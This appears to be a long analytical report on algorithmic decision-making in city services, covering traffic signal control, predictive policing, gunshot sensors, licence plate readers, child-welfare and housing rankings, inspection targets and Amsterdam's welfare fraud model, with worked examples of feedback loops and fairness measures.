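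Reinforcement learning has produced larger gains. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports 46.3 per cent less vehicle delay than fixed timings at one simulated junction, and 34.4 per cent less than signals that respond to sensors. In *DeCoR*, Poudel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to reduce delay for both pedestrians and vehicles, using demand recorded on a real 750-metre street. Pedestrians waited 79 per cent less than under fixed timings, and vehicles 65 per cent less. Fixed timings are easy to beat, but the result suggests that software can help both groups at once when its objective includes both.

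Fairness is also sometimes defined very narrowly in this research. *Fair and Safe* (2025) gives priority to vehicles that have waited longer or had fewer recent turns, but it typically counts only the last 2.5 seconds. That may be enough to decide which of two cars goes first, but it would not help a street where traffic waits longer than on others every morning.

The Esslingen, single-junction and *DeCoR* results all come from simulations, whereas Surtrac, City Brain, Green Light and Sydney's shorter cycle have run on real streets. *C-EQ-ALINEA* (2026), a paper on motorway ramps, describes fair reinforcement learning as still too opaque and unreliable for safety-critical traffic control. A city can reduce the risk by first running new software in the background, as Pittsburgh did with its Surtrac upgrade, and comparing its proposed timings with the real ones. This can reveal a side street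 that would get too little green time, but only a street trial can show whether people cross against the lights or drivers take a different route.

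## Sending police patrols and sensors to neighbourhoods

The benefits and harms of policing often fall on the same household. A mother on a street with frequent shootings has more to gain than most people from a patrol that arrives in four minutes, but that patrol may also be more likely to stop her teenage son.

Many people want the police both to protect them and to show restraint. When Gallup asked Black Americans in 2020 how much time police should spend in their area, 61 per cent said the same as now, 20 per cent said more and 19 per cent said less. Yet fewer than one in five were very confident that local police would treat them with courtesy and respect. The survey was national and did not ask about software, so a city would have to survey residents of the streets its system covers. It should ask separately how fast officers should arrive and how often they may stop people who have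 done nothing wrong, because "Do you want more police?" combines the two questions.

### Five systems and their proxies

| System | What it tries to find | Proxy | Who pays for a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place-based prediction | The small areas with the most crime today | Recorded crime | People who live there or pass through |
| Person-based risk list | People likely to shoot someone or be shot | Past arrests and victimisation | The person on the list |
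| Gunshot detection | As much outdoor gunfire as possible | Loud bangs that several sensors pick up | Whoever is on the street when officers arrive |
| Licence plate reader | Cars that police are looking for | The plate, in place of the driver | Drivers with misread plates, and anyone an officer looks up without good reason |
| Face recognition | The stored photographs most like a suspect's | Similarity, in place of identity | People who resemble the suspect |

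PredPol, once the best-known American system for predicting where crime will happen, used a model of earthquakes. Each recorded crime raises the expected number nearby for a while, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks:

expected crimes per day = background rate + Σ θω × e^(−ω × days since each recorded crime)

Here θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω controls how quickly the effect fades. If ω is 0.1, a burglary yesterday counts about 18 times as much as one 30 days ago. Police then patrol the areas with the highest totals.

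The formula does not include race, and the company argued that this ruled out the civil-rights violations seen with other methods, according to The Markup (2021). But police record a crime only if somebody reports it or an officer discovers it. The formula therefore predicts where police will record crime, which partly depends on where officers have already been.

### A feedback loop between two districts

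Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police hold 60 crime records from the first and 40 from the second, perhaps because a former commander preferred to patrol the first. Each week, software sends patrols to the district with more records, where they record five more crimes. After 20 weeks, the records stand at 160 and 40. The first district's share has risen from 60 to 80 per cent, although crime is still equal. A check of the predictions would show that they had succeeded every week, because police found crime wherever the software sent them.

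In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues studied a milder version, in which patrols are assigned to districts at random, with odds proportional to each district's recorded crime. If two districts have equal crime rates, the final split of patrols depends on the starting records and on luck. If one has a crime rate of 10 per cent and the other 11 per cent, nearly all patrols eventually go to the second. Adding crimes that residents report to the records weakens the loop but does not remove it.

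They propose discarding some of the crimes that officers discover. The more likely patrols were to visit a district, the more of its discovered crimes the city leaves out of the software's data. In the example, it would work like this in the first week, on average:

| | First district | Second district |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a patrol | 60% | 40% |
| Crimes found if patrols go there | 5 | 5 |
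| New records without the correction | 3 | 2 |
| Share of discovered crimes kept | 40% | 60% |
| New records with the correction | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Without the correction, new records arrive in the same 60–40 ratio as the old ones, so the software cannot detect that crime is equal in the two districts. With it, both districts gain records at the same rate and the old imbalance slowly fades. After 20 weeks the first district would still have about 57 per cent of the records, and reaching 52 per cent would take roughly three years. Discarding old records would speed up the process.

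The correction works only if patrols visit both districts. If they always go to the district with more records, as in the first version of the example, the software discards everything they find and the records stay at 60 and 40.

The correction also assumes that officers record crime in proportion to how much occurs. Suppose they stop more people in the first district and so record five crimes per visit there, but only three in the second. The corrected records would then settle at 62.5 per cent for the first district, worse than the original 60. Residents' reports can be skewed too, as New York's tree complaints were. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if recorded crime does not track actual crime.

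Even with perfect data, a city would have to choose an objective. Ensign and colleagues define effective policing as giving a district with 10 per cent of the crime 10 per cent of the police. Residents might prefer to count a shooting far more heavily than a stolen bicycle, or to limit the number of stops in any one district.

### Drug crime in Oakland and burglary in Los Angeles

In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested for this kind of loop by running PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crimes in Oakland. They compared the areas it targeted with estimates of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey. Lum summarises the study in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), published by HRDAG, a group that analyses human-rights data.

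Drug arrests were about 200 times as common in West Oakland and around International Boulevard as elsewhere, although estimated drug use was spread much more evenly. A predictive policing algorithm would have sent police back to these areas, targeting Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents even though the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. In a simulation where police found extra crime wherever they went, the algorithm favoured the same areas even more strongly.

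People don't always use drugs at home, so the estimates may be wrong about where the crimes happened. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* replies that about 65 per cent of the incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to occur near home. It adds that the loop would arise even from representative data. A bigger limitation is that the study was a simulation. Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reports that Oakland's police had considered predictive software and turned it down. The city banned it in 2021.

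*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared PredPol's method with the work of crime analysts in three Los Angeles police divisions. Each day, officers received target areas from either the algorithm or an analyst, chosen at random, and did not know which. The trial measured burglary, car theft and theft from cars. According to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of evaluations, patrols that followed the algorithm reduced these crimes by an average of 7.4 per cent per 1,000 minutes of patrol time compared with those that followed analysts.

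This is a respectable result from a strong design, but R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing* points out that several of the researchers had a financial stake in PredPol. It also notes that the research organisation RAND found no meaningful drop in property crime in a randomised trial of a different model in Shreveport, Louisiana.

In 2018 Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler compared arrests by ethnicity in the Los Angeles trial and found no significant difference in each group's share of arrests between algorithm days and analyst days. This is good evidence that the software did not make arrests more unequal than the analysts did. It cannot show that either was fair, because the analysts also worked from police records.

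The Oakland and Los Angeles findings can both be right. Victims usually report a burglary or a stolen car whether or not a patrol is nearby, but few people phone the police to report their own drug use. If a city uses place-based prediction, it should therefore restrict it to crimes that victims normally report.

The Los Angeles police department's inspector general reviewed PredPol in 2019 and could not determine whether it had reduced crime. The department stopped using it in 2020, citing the cost. A year later The Markup analysed predictions that police departments had received and found that they were more often for areas with more Black and Latino residents. Without a reliable measure of all crime, reported or not, it is hard to say how much of that pattern reflected bias and how much reflected where crime happened.

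### Chicago's list of 426 people

In 2013, Chicago police piloted a Strategic Subjects List of the 426 people they estimated to be at the highest risk of gun violence, and passed the names to local commanders for some kind of preventive action. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a RAND evaluation, compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it.

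People on the list were no less likely than the matched comparison group to become victims of a shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for one. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers may have used the list to find suspects for unsolved shootings. They also found no effect on homicides citywide. Matching cannot rule out hidden differences between the two groups, so the evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial. Still, it would have been surprising if the pilot had protected the people listed, because it gave commanders their names without a clear plan for helping them.

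One of them was Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no record of violence. He learned he was on the list when an officer came to his home and warned him not to commit further crimes, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*.

Chicago stopped using its risk scores in late 2019. Its inspector general reported soon afterwards that the scores were unreliable, that officers had too little training in using them, and that the scores could count arrests against people who had not been convicted. Arrests are a poor measure of how dangerous someone is, because they partly reflect how often police patrol that person's street.

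### What a ShotSpotter alert is worth

ShotSpotter detects gunfire through microphones on buildings and street furniture. Software classifies each bang, a company employee reviews it, and police receive an alert if the employee thinks it was a shot. New York had more than 2,000 sensors when its comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog, audited the system in 2024.

The city's contract measured performance with this formula:

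alerts ÷ (alerts + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

In July 2022, for example, ShotSpotter sent 95 alerts in Manhattan, missed 7 shootings and wrongly dismissed 11, for a score of 84 per cent against a target of 90. Alerts count in the company's favour even when nobody has fired a gun, so sending 67 more alerts about car backfires would have raised the score to 90 per cent. Nothing suggests that the company did this, but the contract gave it little reason to avoid false alarms.

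New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* took a different measure, the share of alerts that led police to evidence of a shooting. In June 2023 officers responded to 940 alerts:

| What officers concluded | Alerts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| No evidence either way | 771 | 82% |
| Not gunfire | 47 | 5% |

Some alerts in the middle row may have been gunfire, since somebody can fire into the air and leave before police arrive, but critics often treat them all as false alarms. The share of alerts that were gunfire could be anywhere from 13 to 95 per cent. The police department objected that some alerts are confirmed later, but it does not track these cases. According to Smart Cities Dive, ShotSpotter also said that the audit used the wrong measures.

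Officers spent about 427 hours that month on alerts without a confirmed shooting, which is little time for a force of more than 30,000. The alerts may be a greater burden on residents, because each one sends officers to a street where they expect to find somebody with a gun.

Police reached ShotSpotter alerts in 3 minutes 50 seconds on average, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds for emergency calls about shots outdoors. The department pointed out that callers often hesitate before they phone, so the real gain may be larger. The best evidence in ShotSpotter's favour, given in an appendix, is that nobody had called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings, so police might never have known about them. ShotSpotter found one such shooting for about every 25 alerts that led to no confirmed shooting.

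The auditors also checked where the sensors went. The first ones were in areas with many shootings, which supports the department's account, although five precincts with high numbers of shootings did not get sensors until later. The auditors could not be more exact because ShotSpotter does not disclose the sensors' locations, even to the police.

Chicago's inspector general had found a similar rate in 2021. Of about 50,000 alerts, 9.1 per cent led to documented evidence of a gun crime. Some officers had also started to cite an area's history of alerts as a reason for stopping people there. As a result, anyone near a sensor can come under suspicion, even on nights when it has detected nothing.

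Chicago switched ShotSpotter off in September 2024. New York's police wanted to keep it and rejected the comptroller's advice to evaluate it before renewing. The comptroller sent the renewal back in February 2025 only because the paperwork broke procurement rules, for instance by adding an optional extra year (New York City Comptroller, *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, 2025). In New Bedford, Massachusetts, the contract had expired but the system was still running in August 2026 while the city negotiated with the company (Bianchi and Lennon, *ShotSpotter may not shut down in New Bedford after all*, 2026).

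### Licence plates and who can search for them

The main dispute in 2026 is about licence plate readers. Flock Safety, which sells them, had contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies in February, according to Michigan Public (2026). Police can search the stored images, so a city that buys the cameras to investigate burglaries may also help other agencies find people for unrelated reasons.

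Several cities learned late that outside agencies had been searching their data. In Mountain View, California, unauthorised agencies had searched the city's data for more than a year before the police chief disclosed it (San José Spotlight, 2026). Rogelberg (2026), in *LAPD was one of Flock Safety’s biggest government customers*, describes similar discoveries elsewhere. Police in Dayton, Ohio, found that outside agencies had run more than 7,000 searches related to immigration enforcement, and the city covered all 72 of its cameras with rubbish bags. An audit in Oxnard, California, found that Flock had let outside agencies search the city's data through a nationwide query, even though the police had set the system to prevent it. Flock says that it has no contracts with immigration authorities and that its customers can decide which agencies get access.

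In November 2025, San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board advised the city council to stop using plate readers until police had corrected their annual report, and warned that Flock and the police were breaking the surveillance ordinance (*PAB Review and Recommendation*, 2025). A week later, according to Tamrat, a council committee voted unanimously to disregard the advice. The full council kept the contract in mid-2026.

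On 12 November 2026, news broke that police had allegedly used the cameras in an internal investigation to track one of their officers and a domestic violence victim. Four days later the council voted unanimously to end the programme (PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026)). The vote also covered the city's camera-equipped street lights, according to Hindmon and Rusch's *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* (2026). Mayor Todd Gloria, who had said in October that limiting plate readers made life easier for criminals, promised to turn them off within 24 hours.

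The vote was part of the yearly review that San Diego's ordinance requires. The council president had moved the review forward from December. The board's advice had not stopped the cameras, but the review gave councillors an opportunity to cancel them after changing their minds.

Other cities have made different choices:

| City | Decision in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Albany, California | Let its Flock contract end and rejected a smaller Motorola system |
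| Los Angeles | Let its Flock agreement lapse, then began renegotiating |
| San Jose | Kept the cameras but restricted the programme |
| Oklahoma City | Renewed with new oversight, although police had disclosed two cases of officer misuse |

*Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) attributes Albany's decision to concerns about privacy and immigration enforcement. San Jose's council voted unanimously for its restrictions (KTVU, *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions*, 2026). Oklahoma City's council voted 5–3 to renew its contract (Frank, *Oklahoma City renews Flock surveillance camera contract despite privacy concerns*, 2026). *City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras* (Smothers, 2026) reports that many residents opposed the renewal. Los Angeles wants to own all the data and to prevent Flock from sharing it or using it to train AI. Its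 police can still use plate readers from Axon and Motorola in the meantime.

The campaign group Secure Justice counts 214 cities and counties that have dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026 (TechSpot). Most of the company's customers have stayed.

### Bans, limits, services and maps

A ban is the simplest option and the easiest to enforce. It works best against systems that create new data, because nobody can search images that a city never collected. Banning place-based prediction achieves less, because officers still have to patrol somewhere, and a commander who picks areas from last month's crime map can create the same feedback loop without software.

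A city can limit what police may do in response to a prediction. In 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for theft after face recognition software matched an old driving licence photograph of him to a shop's video. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based on a match alone. A similar rule for ShotSpotter could let officers respond to an alert by looking for casualties and cartridge cases, but forbid them to treat it as grounds for searching whoever is nearby.

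Such rules work only if officers follow them. Mayor Gloria said that San Diego had some of the strongest safeguards in the country, and concluded that "safeguards alone are not enough". Oxnard's experience suggests that software settings can fail too. Deleting plate images within days, unless they relate to an open case, protects people better than rules or settings do, though detectives would lose images they need when somebody reports a crime late.

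Mistakes do less harm when a city sends services instead of officers. Repairing street lights in the wrong place wastes money, but a patrol in the wrong place may stop an innocent person. The READI programme in Chicago offered 18 months of paid work and therapy to men at high risk of gun violence, identified partly by a predictive model. In a randomised trial with 2,456 men, it had no significant effect on the main measure of serious violence. But among men referred by outreach workers, those offered the programme had far fewer arrests for shootings and were shot less often. These results are more promising than those of Chicago's police list, though they suggest that people who knew the men were better than the model at choosing whom the programme could help.

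Publishing maps of patrols, stops and alerts would let residents see which streets get the most of each and help researchers look for feedback loops. Publishing them a month or so late would keep burglars from learning where police will be tomorrow. New York's police responded to a similar proposal by saying that people unfamiliar with the data could misinterpret it. That is a reason to explain the data, but not a strong reason to withhold it. Maps could still harm a neighbourhood's reputation, so they should show what police did there and leave out the software's risk scores.

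These options combine well. For burglary patrols, a city could reasonably use predictions, publish the results and limit what officers may do because of them. It should be much more reluctant to share plate data or keep lists of people, since residents are unlikely to discover a mistake.

### What evidence could settle the argument?

The police argue that crime is concentrated in a few places and that its victims mostly live there, so ignoring the pattern would abandon those victims. Los Angeles's police chief, Jim McDonnell, says that plate readers help to find violent offenders and stolen cars. San Diego's police say theirs have helped in more than 600 investigations, helped them make over 420 arrests and helped them recover $5.8 million in stolen property. These figures would be more persuasive if they showed how many of the cases police could have solved without the cameras.

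Civil liberties groups object that the systems watch everyone to find a few people. The Institute for Justice (2026) argues that plate readers let officers search through ordinary people's movements without a warrant. ACLU's *How to Fight Deployment of Flock* (2026) emphasises that Flock's data has reached immigration authorities. San Diego councilmember Sean Elo-Rivera accepted that the cameras were effective "if you are watching everyone, all the time", and opposed them anyway. No trial can answer this objection, because it concerns what police should be allowed to do even if the systems work. A council that agrees with the objection should treat it as a fixed limit on police surveillance instead of weighing arrests against privacy.

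Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts. A city could turn on gunshot sensors in randomly chosen areas, leave them off in similar ones, and compare how many shooting victims survive and how many people police stop without finding anything. It could also fire blanks at recorded times to measure how many shots the sensors miss, and set off fireworks to measure how often they raise false alarms. For plate readers, an outside reviewer could check a random sample of solved cases to see whether the plate data was necessary, and a random sample of searches to see whether each had a lawful reason.

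The police have a strong case for the sensors if they save lives without leading to many fruitless stops, and a weak one if they mostly produce stops. A mixed result is more likely, and residents should then judge the specific tradeoff. In New York, that would mean asking people who live near the sensors whether finding one more shooting is worth 25 visits from officers who find no proof of one.

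## Rationing inspections, benefit checks and housing help

New York's child-welfare agency, the Administration for Children's Services, carries out about 50,000 investigations a year. It has enough staff to give about 3,000 of them, or 6 per cent, an extra review. It also has 100 housing vouchers for families who receive its prevention services. A model helps the agency choose families in both cases, but a high score may lead to an extra review in the first case and a housing voucher in the second.

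### 3,000 reviews and 100 vouchers

Ten days into an investigation, the first model estimates how likely the agency is to substantiate an allegation of physical or sexual abuse in the next 24 months. The cases with the highest scores get the extra review. According to the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation, reviewers look for gaps in the investigators' work, and neither group sees the scores. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) reports that reviewers can also tell investigators to interview relatives or consult lawyers and clinical experts. The agency does not tell families or their lawyers when the model has flagged a family.

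The Markup obtained the agency's internal audit of an earlier version, which used 279 variables. Some, such as the family's neighbourhood, can act as partial proxies for race. Severe harm is so rare that the model's predictions about flagged cases are "more likely to be incorrect than correct", but it still identified past cases of harm more accurately than the agency's old criteria, such as whether the child was under one.

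That is a good reason to prefer the model to the old criteria, provided that the reviews help. The agency hasn't studied whether they do, and a spokesperson told The Markup that it could not feasibly design an experiment to find out. It could at least compare families just above the cut-off with families just below it, who should be very similar except for the review. It would have to measure something other than substantiated allegations, because the reviews may themselves uncover more of them.

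The voucher model estimates how likely a family is to apply and qualify for a homeless shelter within 12 months. A service provider then assesses the family's housing needs, and the agency also finds families in other ways. Defector's *New York's Use of AI for Family Policing* objects that the ranking hides a political choice to leave most families without help. The objection is fair about the number of vouchers, but without the model the city would still have the same 100 vouchers and would have to hand them out another way. The agency could make the shortage visible by publishing how many high-risk families got nothing.

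### Need, risk, benefit or time waited

A ranking can track need, which is how badly off someone is now, or risk, which is the chance of a bad outcome without help. It can also track expected benefit, meaning how much the help would reduce that chance, or simply how long someone has waited. Suppose four families want one voucher:

| Family | Situation | Chance of entering a shelter without the voucher | Chance with it | Reduction | Months waited |
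| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Seriously ill child in a damp room | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 5 |
| B | Eviction notice and heavy debts | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 3 |
| C | Parent has just lost a job | 50% | 10% | 40 points | 2 |
| D | Staying with relatives | 30% | 15% | 15 points | 14 |

Ranking by need would probably put A first. Ranking by risk would favour B, by expected benefit C, and by time waited D.

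Researchers have mostly worked on predicting risk. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (2024) found that 31 of 58 algorithms predicted homelessness or related harms, and that these projects tended to equate predicting risk with deciding who should get help. But B's high risk does not mean a voucher would help B much. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that ranking by risk alone can be inefficient when the people at highest risk are not those who would gain most from help.

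The same paper gives two reasons why a city might still rank by risk. The city may have strong moral grounds for helping the people in most danger first. Benefit is also much harder to estimate than risk, because nobody can observe what happens to the same family both with and without a voucher.

In American homelessness services, federal guidelines often ask caseworkers to put the most vulnerable first, while funders judge agencies by how many households leave homelessness, according to *Discretionary Trees* (2023). An agency would therefore look more successful if it chose households more likely to leave homelessness over the more vulnerable ones the guidelines favour.

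Need is hard to measure too. Los Angeles used a questionnaire that scored homeless people from 0 to 17 and gave those who scored 8 or more priority for housing with support services. White clients tended to score higher than others, and the score did not measure vulnerability accurately (*Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025)). Human judgement is not obviously better. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (2024) describes an earlier New York study in which a model with 15 risk factors would have outperformed staff at selecting people at risk.

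Time waited is easy to check, though it favours people who heard about the scheme early. One large American county sorts people into queues by their predicted risk of homelessness, then serves each queue in order of arrival. *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (2026) proposes assigning some of the priority at random so that the county can learn how much housing helps. The researchers tested the design on records of 2,317 people but simulated the outcomes, assuming that housing helped everyone equally, so their test cannot show who benefits most. Until a city has that evidence, the county's combination of risk and waiting time seems a reasonable choice for vouchers.

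Staff may also ignore a ranking. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but ignored those in the middle, and they rarely changed a decision to match a score. In New York, the reviewers work from the ranked list without seeing the scores, so they have less opportunity to correct the ranking.

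### Response times for city inspections

Cities often promise to deal with a problem within a set time. San Francisco and Philadelphia, for instance, aim to repair 90 per cent of potholes within three days. With a fixed number of staff, a shorter target for one neighbourhood usually means a longer one elsewhere.

*Redesigning Service Level Agreements* (Liu and Garg, 2024) studies how New York's parks department could set targets for inspecting street trees. The department's published targets are 8 days for illegal damage to a tree and 14 days for a hazardous tree, although inspectors generally get to the hazardous trees sooner. Some cities set targets from past performance, which keeps the targets achievable but preserves any unfairness in how the city used to allocate its staff.

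In Liu and Garg's simplest model, the city needs spare capacity to keep a promise, and halving the target time doubles the spare capacity it needs. The amount is the same for a long queue as for a short one, so a short target does more good where more people are waiting. Queens produces four times as many tree requests as the Bronx. If the requests were equally urgent and inspectors dealt with the same share of them, the most efficient targets might be 5 days in Queens and 10 in the Bronx. The average target across all requests would be:

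(4 × 5 + 1 × 10) ÷ 5 = 6 days

A Bronx resident would then wait twice as long for the same problem. With the same spare capacity, the city could instead promise 6⅔ days in both boroughs, which would raise the average by 11 per cent. The trade-off is larger when boroughs differ more or when the department has little spare capacity.

Real inspectors never reach many of the reported trees, so Liu and Garg also built a more realistic simulation from 75,076 inspection requests made in 2019. They gave each type of problem in each borough a cost:

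cost per request = priority × (share inspected × median delay + share not inspected × 100 days)

If inspectors reach 80 per cent of trees with a median delay of 10 days, the penalty is 28 times the priority. If they reach 90 per cent with a median delay of 15 days, the penalty is 23.5 times the priority, so the slower service scores better. The efficiency loss is the total penalty across all requests. The equity loss is the gap between the boroughs with the highest and lowest penalties for each type of problem, summed across all types.

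| Policy, tested on 2019 data | Efficiency loss | Equity loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the city actually did | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Most efficient | 0.800 | 0.825 |
| Most equitable | 0.902 | 0.426 |
| Balanced | 0.808 | 0.447 |

The most equitable policy is 12.8 per cent less efficient than the most efficient one but reduces the equity loss by 48.3 per cent. The balanced policy is nearly as equitable and loses only 1 per cent of efficiency. All three improve on what the city did, partly because a long delay in one borough also adds to the citywide total. Letting inspectors work across borough boundaries would improve efficiency by about a further 5.1 per cent.

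When Liu and Garg tested the same three policies on 2021 and 2022 data, all of them still beat the city's actual performance. But in 2021 the supposedly most equitable policy was also the most efficient. The simulation is therefore good evidence that the city could improve both efficiency and equity, but weaker evidence about how much efficiency it must give up for equity.

The balanced policy would also cut the Bronx's share of inspections from 11.6 to 9.2 per cent. Residents there already wait a long time for the city to act, so the department should show them the expected delays before it moves any inspectors. The targets count time only from the first report, so they don't address slower reporting in places like Queens, though Liu and Garg note that a city could add estimates of the reporting delay.

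### Amsterdam's plan for fairer benefit checks

Late inspections harm the people waiting for them, while benefit fraud checks often harm the people the city selects. In Amsterdam, investigators can demand bank records from social assistance applicants, summon them to city hall or visit their homes, and payments may stop during the investigation. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

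In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would replace caseworkers in choosing which applications to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of their applications, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year. It had reason to be careful, because the Dutch government fell in 2021 over a national scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud.

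Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city chose a type of model whose workings staff could follow, and left out gender and nationality. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee checks whether a flagged case deserves investigation, another investigates, and a third decides on the benefit.

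Rotterdam had been much less careful. From 2017 to 2021 it used a model to give benefit recipients risk scores, and it investigated those who scored highest. The model appears to have discriminated by gender and language skill (*Rotterdam Risk Score*). The city told journalists that it had never tested for such bias.

### The Participation Council's advice to stop

Amsterdam presented Smart Check in late 2021 to its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It argued that using age as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory and that the system lacked democratic control. It also called processing everyone's personal data "disproportionate" when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

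The city removed age and some other variables and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, but it continued with the project. The City of Amsterdam later described the council's role as crucial, but the council influenced the design of a system that it did not want at all. Elected councillors had even less influence. They learned about the pilot in March 2023, the month it was due to begin, after staff had worked on the project for years.

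### Four ways to count the errors

The city first tested the model's fairness in May 2022, after the Participation Council had given its advice. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's error rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. They imply roughly these numbers for every 1,000 people in each group:

| Outcome | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
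| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, and the application did need investigation | 209 | 353 |
| Flagged, but it did not | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, but it did need investigation | 261 | 244 |
| Not flagged, and it did not | 393 | 226 |

In the next table, a blameless applicant is one whose application did not need investigation. A false positive is a blameless applicant whom the model flags.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
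| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share flagged | flagged ÷ everyone | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | false positives ÷ flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | false positives ÷ everyone | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | false positives ÷ blameless | 25.86% | 43.88% |

For Dutch applicants, for example, the false discovery rate is 137 ÷ (209 + 137), and the false positive rate is 137 ÷ (137 + 393). The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of the measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse by the false discovery rate, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more often wrong.

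The four measures cannot all be equal across the two groups, because two of them are linked:

false positive share = false positive rate × share of the group that is blameless

About 53 per cent of the Dutch group were blameless, compared with 40 per cent of the non-Dutch group. If the false positive rate were 30 per cent for both, the false positive share would be about 16 per cent for Dutch applicants and 12 per cent for non-Dutch ones. Both measures could be equal across the two groups only if the model never flagged a blameless person. Even then, it would have to flag a larger share of the non-Dutch group to catch every real problem.

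A more accurate model could narrow all four gaps at once, though it couldn't close them all. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes a little too far in comparing this to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

There is also some reason to doubt the underlying rates. They imply that 47 per cent of Dutch and 60 per cent of non-Dutch applications needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people on benefits. The figures probably come from an unusual set of cases that the city used to build or test the model. Staff had also decided which cases counted as needing investigation, so their bias may explain part of the difference between the groups.

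### Which measure should Amsterdam have chosen?

The city chose to equalise the false positive share, so that each group would carry the same burden of unnecessary investigations. This measure focuses on the harm that worried residents. It is also practical, because the city only has to check the people the model flags. Calculating the false positive rate would also require finding out how many of the others were blameless.

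But a blameless applicant might care more about the false positive rate, the share of such applicants who are flagged. If the model wrongly flagged 14 per cent of all applicants in each group, a blameless Dutch person would have a 26 per cent chance of an investigation and a blameless non-Dutch person a 35 per cent chance. The gap shrinks when few applications in either group have problems. If 97 per cent of one group and 94 per cent of the other were blameless, the chances would be 14.4 and 14.9 per cent. For a system that screens every applicant, the city's choice was therefore more reasonable than it appears from its test data.

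### The bias that changed direction

On the city's chosen measure, the first model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag someone without Dutch citizenship than a Dutch citizen. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

The city responded by reweighting the training data. Among past cases that had needed investigation, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less. Among cases that had not needed it, the city did the opposite. The model then learned from data in which non-Western nationality was less strongly linked to needing investigation.

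This nearly eliminated the difference in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still be unfair to migrant women even if results were equal for migrants overall.

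The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in a pilot that it says lasted from April to August 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

Accounts differ on whether the pilot improved accuracy. The City of Amsterdam says the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. It also says its bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found the model mostly led to more investigations and was barely better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

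Lighthouse's account is more convincing because Lighthouse published its method and data and offered an explanation for what went wrong. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, a far higher share than among real applicants, so a cut-off of 0.56 flagged too many people. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off. It is harder to explain why the bias changed direction, which may have been partly due to chance.

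It is also unclear what the city compared the model with. Lighthouse states that the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, which left no caseworkers' choices for comparison. But the Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed the same applications. Unless caseworkers chose independently from the same applications, neither side can be sure how the model's performance compared with theirs.

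### Why the city ended it

In early November 2023, de Zwart recommended ending the project. He argued that it risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot. The elected city council agreed on 17 April 2024. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

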